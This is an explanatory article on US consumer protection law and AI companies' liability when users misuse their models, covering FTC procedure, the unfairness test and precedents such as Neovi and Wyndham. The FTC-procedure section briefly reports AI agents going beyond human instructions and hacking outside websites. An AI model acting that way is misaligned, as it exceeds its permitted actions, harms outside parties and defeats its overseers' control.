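# Consumer protection law and AI developers' liability for misuse of their models

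## What consumer protection law covers and who enforces it

Consumer protection law prohibits businesses from deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. In the United States it consists mainly of Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act and a broadly similar statute in every state. Legislators wrote most of it decades before anyone sold access to an AI model, but regulators now use it against AI companies, sometimes over harm that the companies' customers did to other people.

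Suppose that one company, the developer, trains a language model. A second company, the deployer, builds an email-writing service on the model and sells subscriptions. A subscriber, the user, has the service write thousands of messages that seem to come from a bank. A retired teacher who has never heard of either company believes one of the messages and sends the user $8,000. (One firm can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.)

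The user has clearly broken the law, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and stopping one fraudster doesn't prevent others from using the same service. Regulators therefore also look at the deployer, which has the subscriber's account and payment details, and the developer, which decides what the model will refuse to write. It is much less clear whether either company can be held liable.

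Lawsuits against AI companies often combine claims that rest on different facts. A company may have lied about its product, for example by advertising a chatbot as safe when its own tests showed otherwise. The product may have hurt the person using it, for example with bad medical advice. Or a user may have used the product to harm someone else, as in the teacher's case. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on June 1, 2026, includes all three kinds of claim. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings. The allegation about killings is the hard one for consumer protection law, because the victims bought nothing from OpenAI and read none of its advertising,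 and the person who directly harmed them was a user, not the company.

### Section 5 and the state statutes

Section 5 outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC (2025) explains that a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The definition of deception comes from an FTC policy statement. Congress added the unfairness test to the statute in 1994 to limit what the FTC may declare unlawful.

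Section 5 covers most businesses, except banks, common carriers and some others. It also applies to practices in foreign commerce that cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States, according to its text on govinfo, the federal government's publications site. A foreign developer is therefore not exempt merely because it trained its model abroad. This foreign coverage expires on September 30, 2027 unless Congress renews it.

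Only the FTC can bring a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, so consumers and states have to rely on state law. The treatise chapter *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws* divides most state consumer protection statutes into "Little FTC Acts", which copy Section 5, and acts based on a uniform model law on deceptive trade practices. State attorneys general enforce the state statutes, and consumers in every state can also sue over at least some violations.

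State consumer protection laws differ in ways that matter a great deal for misuse. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018) compared the statutes of all fifty states for the National Consumer Law Center. Seven had no broad ban on unfair practices, which left deception as the main ground for a claim, and a developer that made no false statements may not have deceived anyone. Three (Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming) let the attorney general act only on proof that the business acted knowingly or intentionally. Twenty-one barred consumers from suing over intangible injuries such as invasion of privacy, which is a serious gap if the harm is a fake sexual image. In Illinois, whose statute Carter otherwise rates as strong, court decisions had left it unclear how far the law applies to those who profit from other people's deception, which may be the most important question for an AI company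 whose customers commit fraud.

Some of Carter's survey is now out of date. New York's main statute covered only deception until the FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, took effect on February 17, 2026. The act adds unfair and abusive practices, but only the attorney general can enforce the new parts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026). The law firm Skadden advises companies to review their use of AI and algorithms in light of the act (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, *Businesses Beware*, 2026).

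### How an FTC case proceeds

The FTC normally keeps an investigation secret until it files a complaint, but it can disclose one when it thinks the public interest warrants it. It did so on September 30, 2026, when a spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to an ABC News report described in *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), from the AI news blog Bot Mutiny. The Associated Press story mentions recent cases in which AI agents went beyond human instructions and hacked outside websites. If those cases are the FTC's concern, its investigation is related to misuse but different from it, because no dishonest user was involved.

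The next step is to compel evidence. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, as Curi reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). These were civil investigative demands, though headlines such as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) call them subpoenas. Civil investigative demands are the only compulsory tool of this sort that the FTC's consumer protection staff may use in such cases. A subpoena can compel existing documents and testimony, while a civil investigative demand can also require a company to answer questions in writing.

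Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to Axios's unnamed source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wants material on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it plans to make executives testify. Under Section 5, weak safeguards might support a charge of unfairness, and marketing that overstated them might support a charge of deception. A company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel a demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

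Many investigations end there. The commissioners issue a complaint setting out the charges if they have "reason to believe" that the company has violated the law and think a proceeding would be in the public interest. Most companies would rather settle at this point. A company that settles signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to appeal. The FTC then takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final.

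A company that contests an FTC complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission, which issued the complaint. The company can appeal to an independent court, a federal court of appeals, only after the Commission rules, and that court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them. The FTC can also skip the internal trial and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

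### What a complaint, a consent order and a judgment are worth

News reports use the word "complaint" for documents of very different legal weight. When an advocacy group writes to the FTC about a chatbot, it has filed a complaint in the everyday sense, which anyone can do. The letter may contain good evidence and a good legal argument, but it is not a ruling, and the FTC has no duty to act on it.

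When the FTC issues a complaint, a majority of the voting commissioners have found reason to believe that a practice was illegal, and lawyers read such complaints closely as a guide to what the agency will pursue. But the claims in a complaint are still allegations, whether it comes from the FTC or a state attorney general files it in court. If a judge refuses to dismiss a state's case, the ruling usually means only that the alleged facts would amount to a violation if the state proved them.

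A consent order binds only the company that signed it, and no judge has tested the legal theory behind it. Under Section 5, when the FTC has won a contested case inside the agency and issued a final order, it can seek penalties from other companies that later engage in the same practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. Congress excluded consent orders from this power in 1994. Even after a contested case, an outside company can have the facts tried afresh and ask the court to review the FTC's reading of the law. A developer that ignores another developer's settlement therefore takes a business risk, but doing so does not make it liable for penalties.

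A later Commission can also undo a consent order. The FTC voted 2–0 to set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after finding that the original complaint had not described a violation.

Court judgments, unlike settlements, can bind other courts. A decision by a federal court of appeals binds the trial courts in its region, and one by the Supreme Court binds them all. State courts have final authority to interpret their own statutes, though many look to federal decisions for guidance. A single appellate ruling on AI misuse would therefore carry more legal weight than a dozen settlements.

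### Injunctions, refunds and penalties

For decades the FTC preferred to recover money for consumers by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which provides for injunctions. Many courts read that power to include refunds. In one such case, a court ordered Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). It held that an injunction concerns future conduct, and that Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the act, on stricter conditions.

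Those conditions make for a slow route. As Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains, the FTC must first complete a case inside the agency and then bring a second one in federal court, generally within three years of the violation. A bill introduced in 2021 would have restored the old power, but the FTC's 2025 overview still lists only injunctions under Section 13(b). The remedies now look like this:

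| Route | What the FTC must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Order from the agency, Section 5(b) | An unfair or deceptive practice, past or present | An order to stop |
| Federal court, Section 13(b) | A violation that is happening or about to happen | An injunction |
| Federal court after a final contested order, Section 19 | Conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent | Redress for consumers |
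| Penalty for breaking an order, Section 5(l) | A breach by a company that the order binds | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| Penalty for breaking an FTC rule, Section 5(m)(1)(A) | Actual knowledge, or knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply | Up to $53,088 per violation |

The penalty figures come from eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) and were still in force in July 2026. The rules in the last row are regulations that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists four examples, including the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Review and Testimonials Rule. None of the four is specifically about AI models.

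A developer's first violation of Section 5 therefore carries no federal penalty if there is no earlier order against the developer and no rule covers its conduct. Redress is possible in principle, but the test of dishonesty or fraud would be hard to meet against a company whose safeguards were merely too weak. It would be easier to meet against one that lied about its safeguards or kept a known fraud ring as a paying customer. A developer that has already fixed the problem can also argue that it is neither violating the law nor about to, which would defeat a suit under Section 13(b) but not an administrative case within the agency.

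A first violation can cost a company far more under state law than under federal law. Carter found that most states allow penalties for an initial violation, with ceilings from $1,000 to $50,000. Where the ceiling applies to each violation, the maximum total also depends on how many violations a court counts. If a court treated 10,000 scam emails as 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $10 million in a state with a $1,000 ceiling and $500 million in a state with a $50,000 ceiling.

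### How this differs from suing for negligence

The teacher's more obvious remedy is a private lawsuit. In a negligence case, she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her loss. In a product liability case, she would have to prove that the product was defective. If she won, she would get damages, but $8,000 would not pay for the lawyers. She also may never learn which model wrote the email.

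A public enforcer does not need an injured plaintiff. The FTC can act before anyone has lost money, because an unfair practice includes one that is *likely* to cause substantial injury. It can also add up thousands of losses that are each too small to sue over. But an injunction does not compensate the teacher, and enforcement depends on who holds office, as the reversal over Rytr showed. State attorneys general are a partial check on this, since a change in the FTC's position does not bind them.

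Public enforcers can also ask a court to order a company to change its future conduct. Florida's suit combines its consumer protection statute with tort claims of public nuisance and breach of a duty of care. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from saying that ChatGPT is safe and to limit how the company collects minors' data. In September 2026, its attorney general also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without guardrails from third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Damages might push a developer to adopt such safeguards, but the developer could also pay and change nothing.

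## The three-part test for an unfair practice

A developer that has not lied about its model can still violate Section 5 if one of its practices is unfair. The FTC has to prove that there is a substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that no benefits outweigh it. It does not have to prove that the company meant any harm. This three-part test is closer to a cost-benefit analysis than to the everyday idea of fairness, mainly because an earlier, vaguer version brought the FTC into serious conflict with Congress.

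### How Congress narrowed the test

Congress banned unfair practices toward consumers in 1938 without defining them. In 1964, while writing a rule on cigarette advertising, the FTC listed three factors it considered: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury. None of these required the agency to look at a practice's benefits.

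The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the list with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co.* (1972). Sperry & Hutchinson issued trading stamps, which shoppers collected and redeemed for gifts, and sued to stop other businesses from exchanging them. The Court said that the FTC, "like a court of equity", could consider public values beyond those in antitrust law. It still refused to uphold the FTC's order against the company, because the agency had justified it on antitrust grounds alone.

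The FTC took the opinion as encouragement. Beales, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, recounts the results in *The FTC's Use of Unfairness Authority* (2003). The agency tried to ban all advertising to children, arguing that it was immoral and contrary to general policies of protecting them. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, suggested that unfairness might also reach polluters and tax cheats. The Washington Post called the FTC a "National Nanny", and Congress at one point withheld the agency's funding and shut it down for several days.

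In December 1980 the agency retreated in a policy statement addressed to two senators. The FTC (1980) made consumer injury its main criterion and set out the three elements in use today. It dropped the "immoral" factor as redundant, since truly unscrupulous conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. But it kept the option of relying on public policy alone where the policy was clear enough, which a less cautious Commission could have used to revive the old approach. Congress removed that option in 1994 when it put the test into the statute. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC may consider established public policies as evidence, but not as the primary basis for calling a practice unfair.

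If most states make it a crime to publish fake sexual images of real people, the FTC could cite those laws as evidence that such images do serious harm. But it could not declare an image generator unfair merely because the product conflicts with the policy behind those laws. Public policy can also help the company. If a statute expressly permits a practice, the FTC has a reason to reconsider whether the practice does more harm than good.

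Some state courts, including Florida's, still use versions of the older test, so a developer could pass the federal test and fail a state one. Sawchak (2012) complained that North Carolina's courts applied a list of adjectives and usually could not explain why a defendant's conduct fit them or not. He proposed that the courts borrow the federal requirement that the injury be hard to avoid.

### Substantial injury

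Most unfairness cases involve money, and the loss to each person can be small. In 1986 the FTC found that the pest control company Orkin had acted unfairly by raising the fixed annual fee in 207,000 termite contracts. According to Beales, each customer lost about $7 a year, but the increase brought Orkin more than $7.5 million.

Risks to health and safety also count as substantial injury, even when there are very few victims. *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor* (Ohlhausen, 2016) analyzes the leading example, *International Harvester* (1984), in detail. Over more than forty years, the company had made about 1.3 million tractors whose fuel could spurt out and catch fire if the driver opened the tank while it was hot. The FTC knew of only twelve people who had been hurt, but it found the injury substantial because one had died and the others had suffered burns.

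This matters for a model with hundreds of millions of users, whose developer can truthfully say that only a tiny share of use is harmful. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, made a similar argument in 2014 when he dissented from a settlement with Apple. When a parent entered a password during a child's game, Apple allowed further purchases for fifteen minutes without saying so on the screen. Wright compared the tens of thousands of complaints with about fifty billion app downloads and concluded that the harm was not substantial. *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) answered that having a vast user base does not entitle a company to injure large numbers of people. Ohlhausen, who also voted for the settlement, added that comparing harm with benefits at this stage would make the third element superfluous. The majority's reading fits the statute better,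 and it means that an injury does not become less substantial because the developer has many other satisfied customers.

Emotional harm is much harder to fit into this test. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A footnote allows for extreme cases where someone can clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and cites harassing late-night calls from debt collectors as a comparison. Commissioners have disagreed about how broadly to define injury. In *FTC v. Rapp* (1999), the agency treated the disclosure of private financial information, obtained through deception, as unfair in itself. Commissioner Swindle dissented because nobody had shown a loss of money or an immediate risk to health or safety.

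The 1980 statement does not discuss reputation. If a nurse loses her job because of a fake sexual image, or pays for therapy and for a service that gets the image removed, her financial loss largely settles the question of injury. If she has suffered only humiliation, the FTC would have to rely on the footnote or persuade a court that the statute, which doesn't list kinds of injury, covers more than the statement did.

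Where injury is only "likely", the 1980 statement rules out "trivial or merely speculative" harm but accepts a significant risk of concrete harm. Kelley Drye's *FTC as Data Security Cop Affirmed* finds some support for liability based on such a risk in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about weak computer security. Still, "likely" requires more than "possible". When the FTC withdrew its case against the writing service Rytr, its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* faulted the original complaint for lacking facts to show that substantial injury was likely. Evidence that fraudsters hold accounts with a voice-cloning service, or that they regularly use similar services, would therefore be much stronger than evidence that the service can imitate a relative's voice.

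### Reasonable avoidability

The FTC normally expects consumers to protect themselves by comparing products and rejecting the bad ones. It steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to that choice. Beales gives the examples of fast food and fast cars. Some people think these products do more harm than good, but the FTC is supposed to respect informed buyers' decisions to choose them. The same reasoning helps a developer against many complaints from its own users, if it told them what they needed to know.

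The argument that victims could have avoided the harm does little to help a developer when those victims never used its service. The retired teacher who believed the fake bank email never chose the email-writing service and could not have declined it. Ramirez and Brill ask whether consumers had an opportunity to make a "free and informed choice" to avoid the harm. Someone who appears in a fake sexual image had even less opportunity, since almost the only sure precaution would have been to keep every photograph of herself off the internet.

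In *International Harvester*, the drivers could have avoided the fires entirely by leaving the fuel cap on until the tractor had cooled, but the FTC held that this was no defense because they did not know about the danger. An AI company could make a similar argument about fraud, since people can hang up and call the bank's real number or agree on a family password. This argument will get stronger as more people learn about cloned voices, but it will probably remain weak, because a person would need to keep up the precaution on every frightening call from a relative, and the FTC noted in 1980 that almost any injury is avoidable in some sense.

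This element comes from a view of consumer protection that treats the consumer as a shopper. Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed* describes how regulators of both parties spent four decades trying to promote informed choice, or "consumer sovereignty". A fraud victim who was not shopping for anything does not fit that view well. But the statute refers to "consumers" rather than to a company's customers, and if strangers count as consumers, they will usually satisfy the second element easily. The developer would then have to contest causation, which the next section covers, or the third element.

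### Countervailing benefits

The benefits that count include lower prices, convenience, better products and stronger competition. Under its 1980 statement, the FTC also considers a remedy's costs to the company and its wider burdens on society, such as restrictions on the flow of information and weaker incentives to innovate. If a safeguard makes a model refuse lawful requests, the FTC has to weigh that burden too.

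The FTC bears the burden of proof. Wright (2014), in *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection*, stressed that unfairness is not strict liability and that the agency must show harm on balance, because many practices that are good for consumers overall also hurt some of them. A 1993 Senate report on the bill that became the 1994 amendments, which Ohlhausen quotes, explains that a numerical analysis would often be unnecessary and sometimes impossible. The FTC must still gather and consider "reasonably available evidence".

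The FTC also faulted the Rytr complaint for asserting, without evidence, that the company's review-writing feature had little or no legitimate use, even though the complaint described it as a quick way to draft reviews. The agency added that consumers benefit from new tools even though "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses". Whether that point defeats an unfairness claim depends on what exactly the FTC accuses the developer of doing. If it always did, no developer of a general-purpose model could ever lose an unfairness case.

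### Describing the practice

The FTC weighed the harms and benefits of International Harvester's failure to warn drivers, rather than those of its tractors. If it had weighed the twelve injuries against the benefits of tractors, the company would have won. The benefit of not warning drivers was the money saved, which the FTC put at no more than $2.8 million, the cost of the warning campaign that the company eventually ran. The FTC found that these savings did not outweigh the burns and the death.

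The Apple majority reasoned in the same way. It objected to Apple's failure to disclose the fifteen-minute window, which a few words on an existing screen would have fixed, and not to the window itself, which is convenient. Wright thought that this framing ignored the benefits of Apple's products as a whole. He and his adviser developed the point in *Stop Chug-a-lug-a-lugin 5 Miles an Hour on Your International Harvester* (Wright and Yun, 2016). They warn that the FTC could condemn any design as long as it could imagine a better one, and argue that a change to one part of a platform affects everybody who uses it. When a federal court sided with the FTC in 2016 in a similar case about in-app purchases on Amazon, Washington Legal Foundation's *Court's FTC v. Amazon Decision Endorses Agency's Disregard for Economic Analysis* (2016) criticized the decision.

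Ohlhausen has the stronger legal argument, because the statute refers to the injury and benefits of an "act or practice", not of a company or a product line. But Wright and Yun have identified a real risk for AI developers: the FTC could always point to one more filter that would have caught a few more fraudsters. The FTC should therefore have to name the missing safeguard and weigh only the harm it would have prevented against all its drawbacks, including expense, lost lawful use and lost privacy.

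Such comparisons can be very sensitive to a single number. Wright estimated that 0.08% of Apple's customers had suffered unauthorized purchases and that each spent $11.95 worth of time getting a refund. A disclosure would then be worthwhile only if it cost every other customer less than a penny per transaction. Ohlhausen objected that he had divided the value of the unauthorized purchases by the value of all the devices Apple sold, although a device costs hundreds of dollars and most purchases inside apps cost very little. Dividing by App Store sales instead gives 4.6%. Using that figure in Wright's formula (0.046 × $11.95 ÷ 0.954) raises the break-even cost to 58 cents, about sixty times as much.

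### An invented example: voice cloning

The numbers in this example are invented. A company sells a service that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Of its 100,000 users, 100 are fraudsters who each steal $20,000 a year by impersonating people's relatives, for a total of $2 million a year. The other users have lawful purposes, such as making audiobooks and dubbing videos, and each gets $100 a year of value beyond what the service costs.

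The practice can first be defined as "offering a voice-cloning service". Lawful users gain almost $10 million, five times what the victims lose, so the practice is not unfair under the test. It would be unfair only if more than about one user in 200 were a fraudster.

The practice could instead be defined as "offering the service without a consent check". The check would require the person whose voice a user wants to copy to read a random sentence aloud, and the service would compare this with the recording to be copied. This would stop 60% of the fraud, preventing $1.2 million in losses. It would cost the company $2 per user and each lawful user an average of $4 in wasted time, abandoned projects and the unpleasantness of giving a company another voice recording, for a total of about $600,000. Leaving out the check is therefore unfair under the test, even though the service as a whole seemed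 acceptable on the same facts.

The answer changes with the share of fraudsters and the burden on lawful users:

| Fraudsters among 100,000 users | Average burden on a lawful user | Losses the check would prevent | Total cost of the check | Does the harm of omitting it outweigh the benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 | $1.2 million | $0.6 million | Yes |
| 10 | $4 | $0.12 million | $0.6 million | No |
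| 100 | $15 | $1.2 million | $1.7 million | No |
| 300 | $15 | $3.6 million | $1.7 million | Yes |

If *s* is the share of fraudsters, the check prevents *s* × 0.6 × $20,000 in losses per user and costs $2 + $4 × (1 − *s*). The benefit equals the cost when *s* is about 0.05%, or one user in 2,000. With the original 100 fraudsters, the check is no longer worthwhile if the average burden on a lawful user exceeds about $10.

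A check can burden a few users severely even if the average burden is small. Suppose that 1,000 users have lost their voices to illness and want to recreate them from old recordings, but cannot read a sentence aloud to pass the check. If the service is worth $1,000 a year to each of them, excluding them adds $1 million to the cost of the check, which then exceeds its benefit. But the company could have staff review these users' medical documents for $50 each, or $50,000 in total. The benefit would then exceed the cost again, even if some fraudsters forged documents and the check stopped 50% of the fraud rather than 60%. The FTC would therefore have a good case if it demanded the check with this alternative, but a losing one if it demanded the check alone.

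The company might also argue that blocked fraudsters would go elsewhere. If half of them moved to a rival without a check and stole as much there, the check would prevent only $600,000 in losses, about what it costs. It is not obvious how much weight a court should give this argument, since every company in the market could make it.

In a real case, nobody would know most of these numbers at the start. The FTC could use a civil investigative demand to get the company's fraud reports and any tests of the safeguard, but those records would not reveal victims who never complained. If users made fake sexual recordings instead of scam calls, much of the harm would have no dollar figure.

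### The objection that the test is too vague

An engineer deciding how readily a model should refuse requests will not find the answer in the statute, which sets no acceptable rate of fraud and lists no required safeguards. The company may learn that it chose wrongly only when the FTC does its own calculation, knowing how users actually misused the product.

Wyndham, a hotel company, made a version of this objection in the 2015 case. According to Gibson Dunn (2015), the FTC alleged that hackers had broken into Wyndham's network three times between 2008 and 2010, leading to more than $10.6 million in fraudulent card charges. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never given fair notice of the security it required, but a federal appeals court disagreed. Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* explains that the company was entitled to notice only of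 the general standard in the statute, which the court read as a cost-benefit analysis. A company has to weigh the probability and expected size of the harm at its present level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. The court held that companies have no right to a rule precise enough to "eliminate all close calls", as quoted in *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority*.

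Judges use similar reasoning in negligence cases, where they may ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the accidents it would have prevented, and engineers in other industries already work under this standard. The FTC can also consider what a company could have known at the time. Ramirez and Brill blamed Apple for leaving the problem in place after tens of thousands of complaints, not for failing to foresee everything that might go wrong with a complicated product. According to JD Supra, the court in *Wyndham* thought the company's exposure should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack.

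The reply is weaker for AI than it was for hotels. The *Wyndham* court pointed out that the FTC had already published a data security guidebook and complaints against other companies, from which Wyndham could have learned what the agency considered inadequate. A developer looking for similar guidance on misuse would find Rytr, where the FTC reversed itself. Even in data security, the FTC has had trouble turning general standards into orders. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order because it required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do.

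## When a company causes harm that its users or outsiders inflict

Under Section 5, a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause" the injury. When a fraudster uses an AI service to steal from someone, the company can argue that the fraudster caused the loss, through a crime the company neither committed nor wanted. Federal courts have rejected that argument in cases about online checks and hotel computers, and the FTC has acted on similar reasoning against sellers of spyware. The argument might work better for the developer of a general-purpose model, depending on which facts mattered in those cases.

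### Qchex and the unverified checks

The leading case is *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Many AI developers have their headquarters in California.

From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran Qchex.com, a website that created checks from bank details that users typed in. To register, a user entered a name and an email address, chose a password and clicked a link that the site sent. The user then entered a bank's routing number and an account number, and needed to add only a payee, an amount and an address to create a check that could be cashed without a signature. If the user chose email delivery, the payee registered with the site and printed the check with special ink and paper. If the user chose ordinary mail, employees of a connected company, G7 Productivity Systems, printed and mailed the check.

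This process did not show that the user had any right to the bank account. Over six years, Qchex froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. The holders of those accounts had supplied over 37,350 bank account numbers and created nearly 155,000 checks. These checks were worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The exact number of fraudulent checks was unknown, but the court thought this share was enough to prove substantial injury.

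The victims did not have to be Qchex's customers. Some, including the University of Chicago, Goldman Sachs and the FTC itself, owned the bank accounts. Others received the checks. One woman had met a man online, and he told her that an acquaintance who owed him money would send her a gift. A Qchex check for $4,000 then arrived in the mail. When she protested that this was too generous, he suggested she keep $1,000 and wire the rest to a friend in Nigeria. She did, the check turned out to be worthless, and she was left owing $3,000 and bank fees.

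Qchex's president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the beginning, and consumers, banks and police warned it in hundreds of letters and thousands of phone calls. The company had a system for spotting unusual activity, blocked internet addresses linked to fraud, and printed a notice on the checks that it could not verify whether the payer had authorized them. But the court found that employees made little use of the monitoring system, and that the other measures either came after the fraud or did nothing about unauthorized accounts.

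In 2005, after meeting with a bankers' association and the federal deposit insurer, Qchex adopted a better precaution. It began paying between three and twenty cents into a user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount, which someone who had merely copied an account number could not do. But the test applied only to newly activated accounts, and a user who passed it for one bank account could then draw on others. It also did not cover emailed checks. The program ended in April 2006, when the payment processor terminated its contract, and the website closed that October.

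### How the court dealt with causation

The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Qchex and its users had both contributed to creating the checks, and that a single violation can have more than one perpetrator. Qchex had argued that only its users could create checks, because nothing happened on the site until a user typed something in. The court answered that, by this logic, a publishing house does not create books, since it cannot print them without an author's words. The users also could not have created the checks without Qchex's software and G7's workers, so the same logic would mean that nobody created them.

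The court also drew on earlier cases about companies indirectly involved in fraud. In *FTC v. Windward Marketing* (1997), telemarketers took money from people's bank accounts for magazine subscriptions the victims did not realize they were buying. Another company, Wholesale Capital, kept some of the bank accounts used to collect the money. It had made no false statements and had not started the scheme, but 40% of the payment drafts came back as unauthorized, and the trial court held it liable. The Ninth Circuit concluded from cases like this one that a company can violate Section 5 by facilitating other people's schemes if the injury is a "predictable consequence", even without actual knowledge of the harm.

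Qchex objected that the FTC Act does not cover aiding and abetting. The court declined to decide that question. In its view, Qchex had caused harm "through its own deeds", by creating and delivering the unverified checks, and had not merely helped others to cause it.

These two parts of the opinion are hard to reconcile. The ruling could cover a great many businesses if facilitating predictable harm is enough for liability, but far fewer if the company has to make and deliver the harmful thing itself. The court didn't have to choose between these readings because Qchex had done both, and lawyers on each side of an AI case will quote the part that supports their position.

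Qchex also pointed out that thieves already had many of the victims' bank details, so those people would have had trouble anyway. The court held that it is no defense that someone else would have harmed the victims. An AI company therefore can't easily argue that it didn't cause an injury because the fraudster would have used a rival service. The court did not address whether a safeguard has less benefit when fraudsters can switch to a rival.

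The trial court ordered Qchex to give up $535,358, its entire revenue with no deduction for costs, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order. The FTC could not obtain that money under Section 13(b) today, because the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision ended monetary awards under that section. It could still obtain the injunction, which barred the defendants from creating or delivering checks for a customer unless they followed specified verification procedures. The injunction mattered because the people behind Qchex had gone on to launch two similar services, Gochex and FreeQuickwire.com.

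A case under state law could come out differently. Qchex cited several decisions under California's unfair competition statute, but the Ninth Circuit refused to consider them because federal courts do not look to state courts to interpret the FTC Act. A developer sued under the California statute could still rely on those decisions.

### Wyndham and foreseeable crime

Outsiders, rather than customers, hacked the hotel company Wyndham. The company argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit said that Wyndham had offered no authority for this principle and that the court could think of none.

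The FTC's allegations explain why the judges were unsympathetic. Wyndham let its hotels store payment card details in readable text. Anyone could get into one hotel's system by typing "micros", the name of the software's maker, as both user name and password. Another hotel connected to the company's network with an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update. Wyndham did not check its network for the hackers' malware after the first attack, and in the second attack the hackers had access for about two months before customers complained of fraudulent charges. In all, the hackers obtained the card details of more than 619,000 people.

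On causation, the court relied on the ordinary negligence rule that a company is generally not immune from liability for foreseeable harm just because someone else's act was a closer cause. It quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Wyndham had not argued that the attacks were unforeseeable, and the court thought that argument would be particularly implausible for the second and third attacks.

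Foreseeability alone would be a very broad basis for liability, since a knife manufacturer can foresee that some buyer will stab someone. But the rule in the Restatement assumes that the defendant was careless, which normally means that it failed to take a precaution it should have taken. In a case against an AI company, the FTC would therefore normally have to identify a safeguard that the company should have had, and it would not be enough to show that everyone knows criminals use AI.

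Wyndham warned that the FTC could next regulate the locks on hotel room doors or sue supermarkets that were slow to sweep up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket that left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell should hardly be immune from liability. This reply does not give AI developers a threshold for how much harm is too much.

*Wyndham* also has less authority on causation than *Neovi*. The Ninth Circuit decided *Neovi* on evidence, whereas the Third Circuit heard an early appeal and assumed that the FTC's allegations were true. It expressly declined to decide whether the complaint adequately alleged every element of unfairness. The victims in *Wyndham* were hotel guests who had given the company their data, and its privacy policy had assured them that it took commercially reasonable precautions. A stranger who receives a fraudulent email has no such relationship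 with the developer of the model that wrote it.

The court's ruling that the statute's general standard gave Wyndham fair notice is probably more useful to the FTC. Wyndham had claimed a right to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the agency required. Courts have applied that strict test when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. But Wyndham had insisted seven times that no FTC interpretation about cybersecurity deserved deference, so the court applied the looser test for statutes that judges interpret themselves. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so AI developers will probably face the looser test too.

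### Spyware that buyers turned on other people

The FTC's spyware cases resemble AI misuse more closely than *Wyndham* does, because the wrongdoers were paying customers and the victims usually had no relationship with the company.

CyberSpy Software sold RemoteSpy, a keylogger (a program that records what someone types). According to the FTC, the company advertised it as a "100% undetectable" way to "Spy on Anyone. From Anywhere." It showed buyers how to disguise the program as a photo attached to an email. When the recipient opened the attachment, the program installed itself and began sending passwords, keystrokes and a list of visited websites to CyberSpy's servers, where the buyer could log in and read them.

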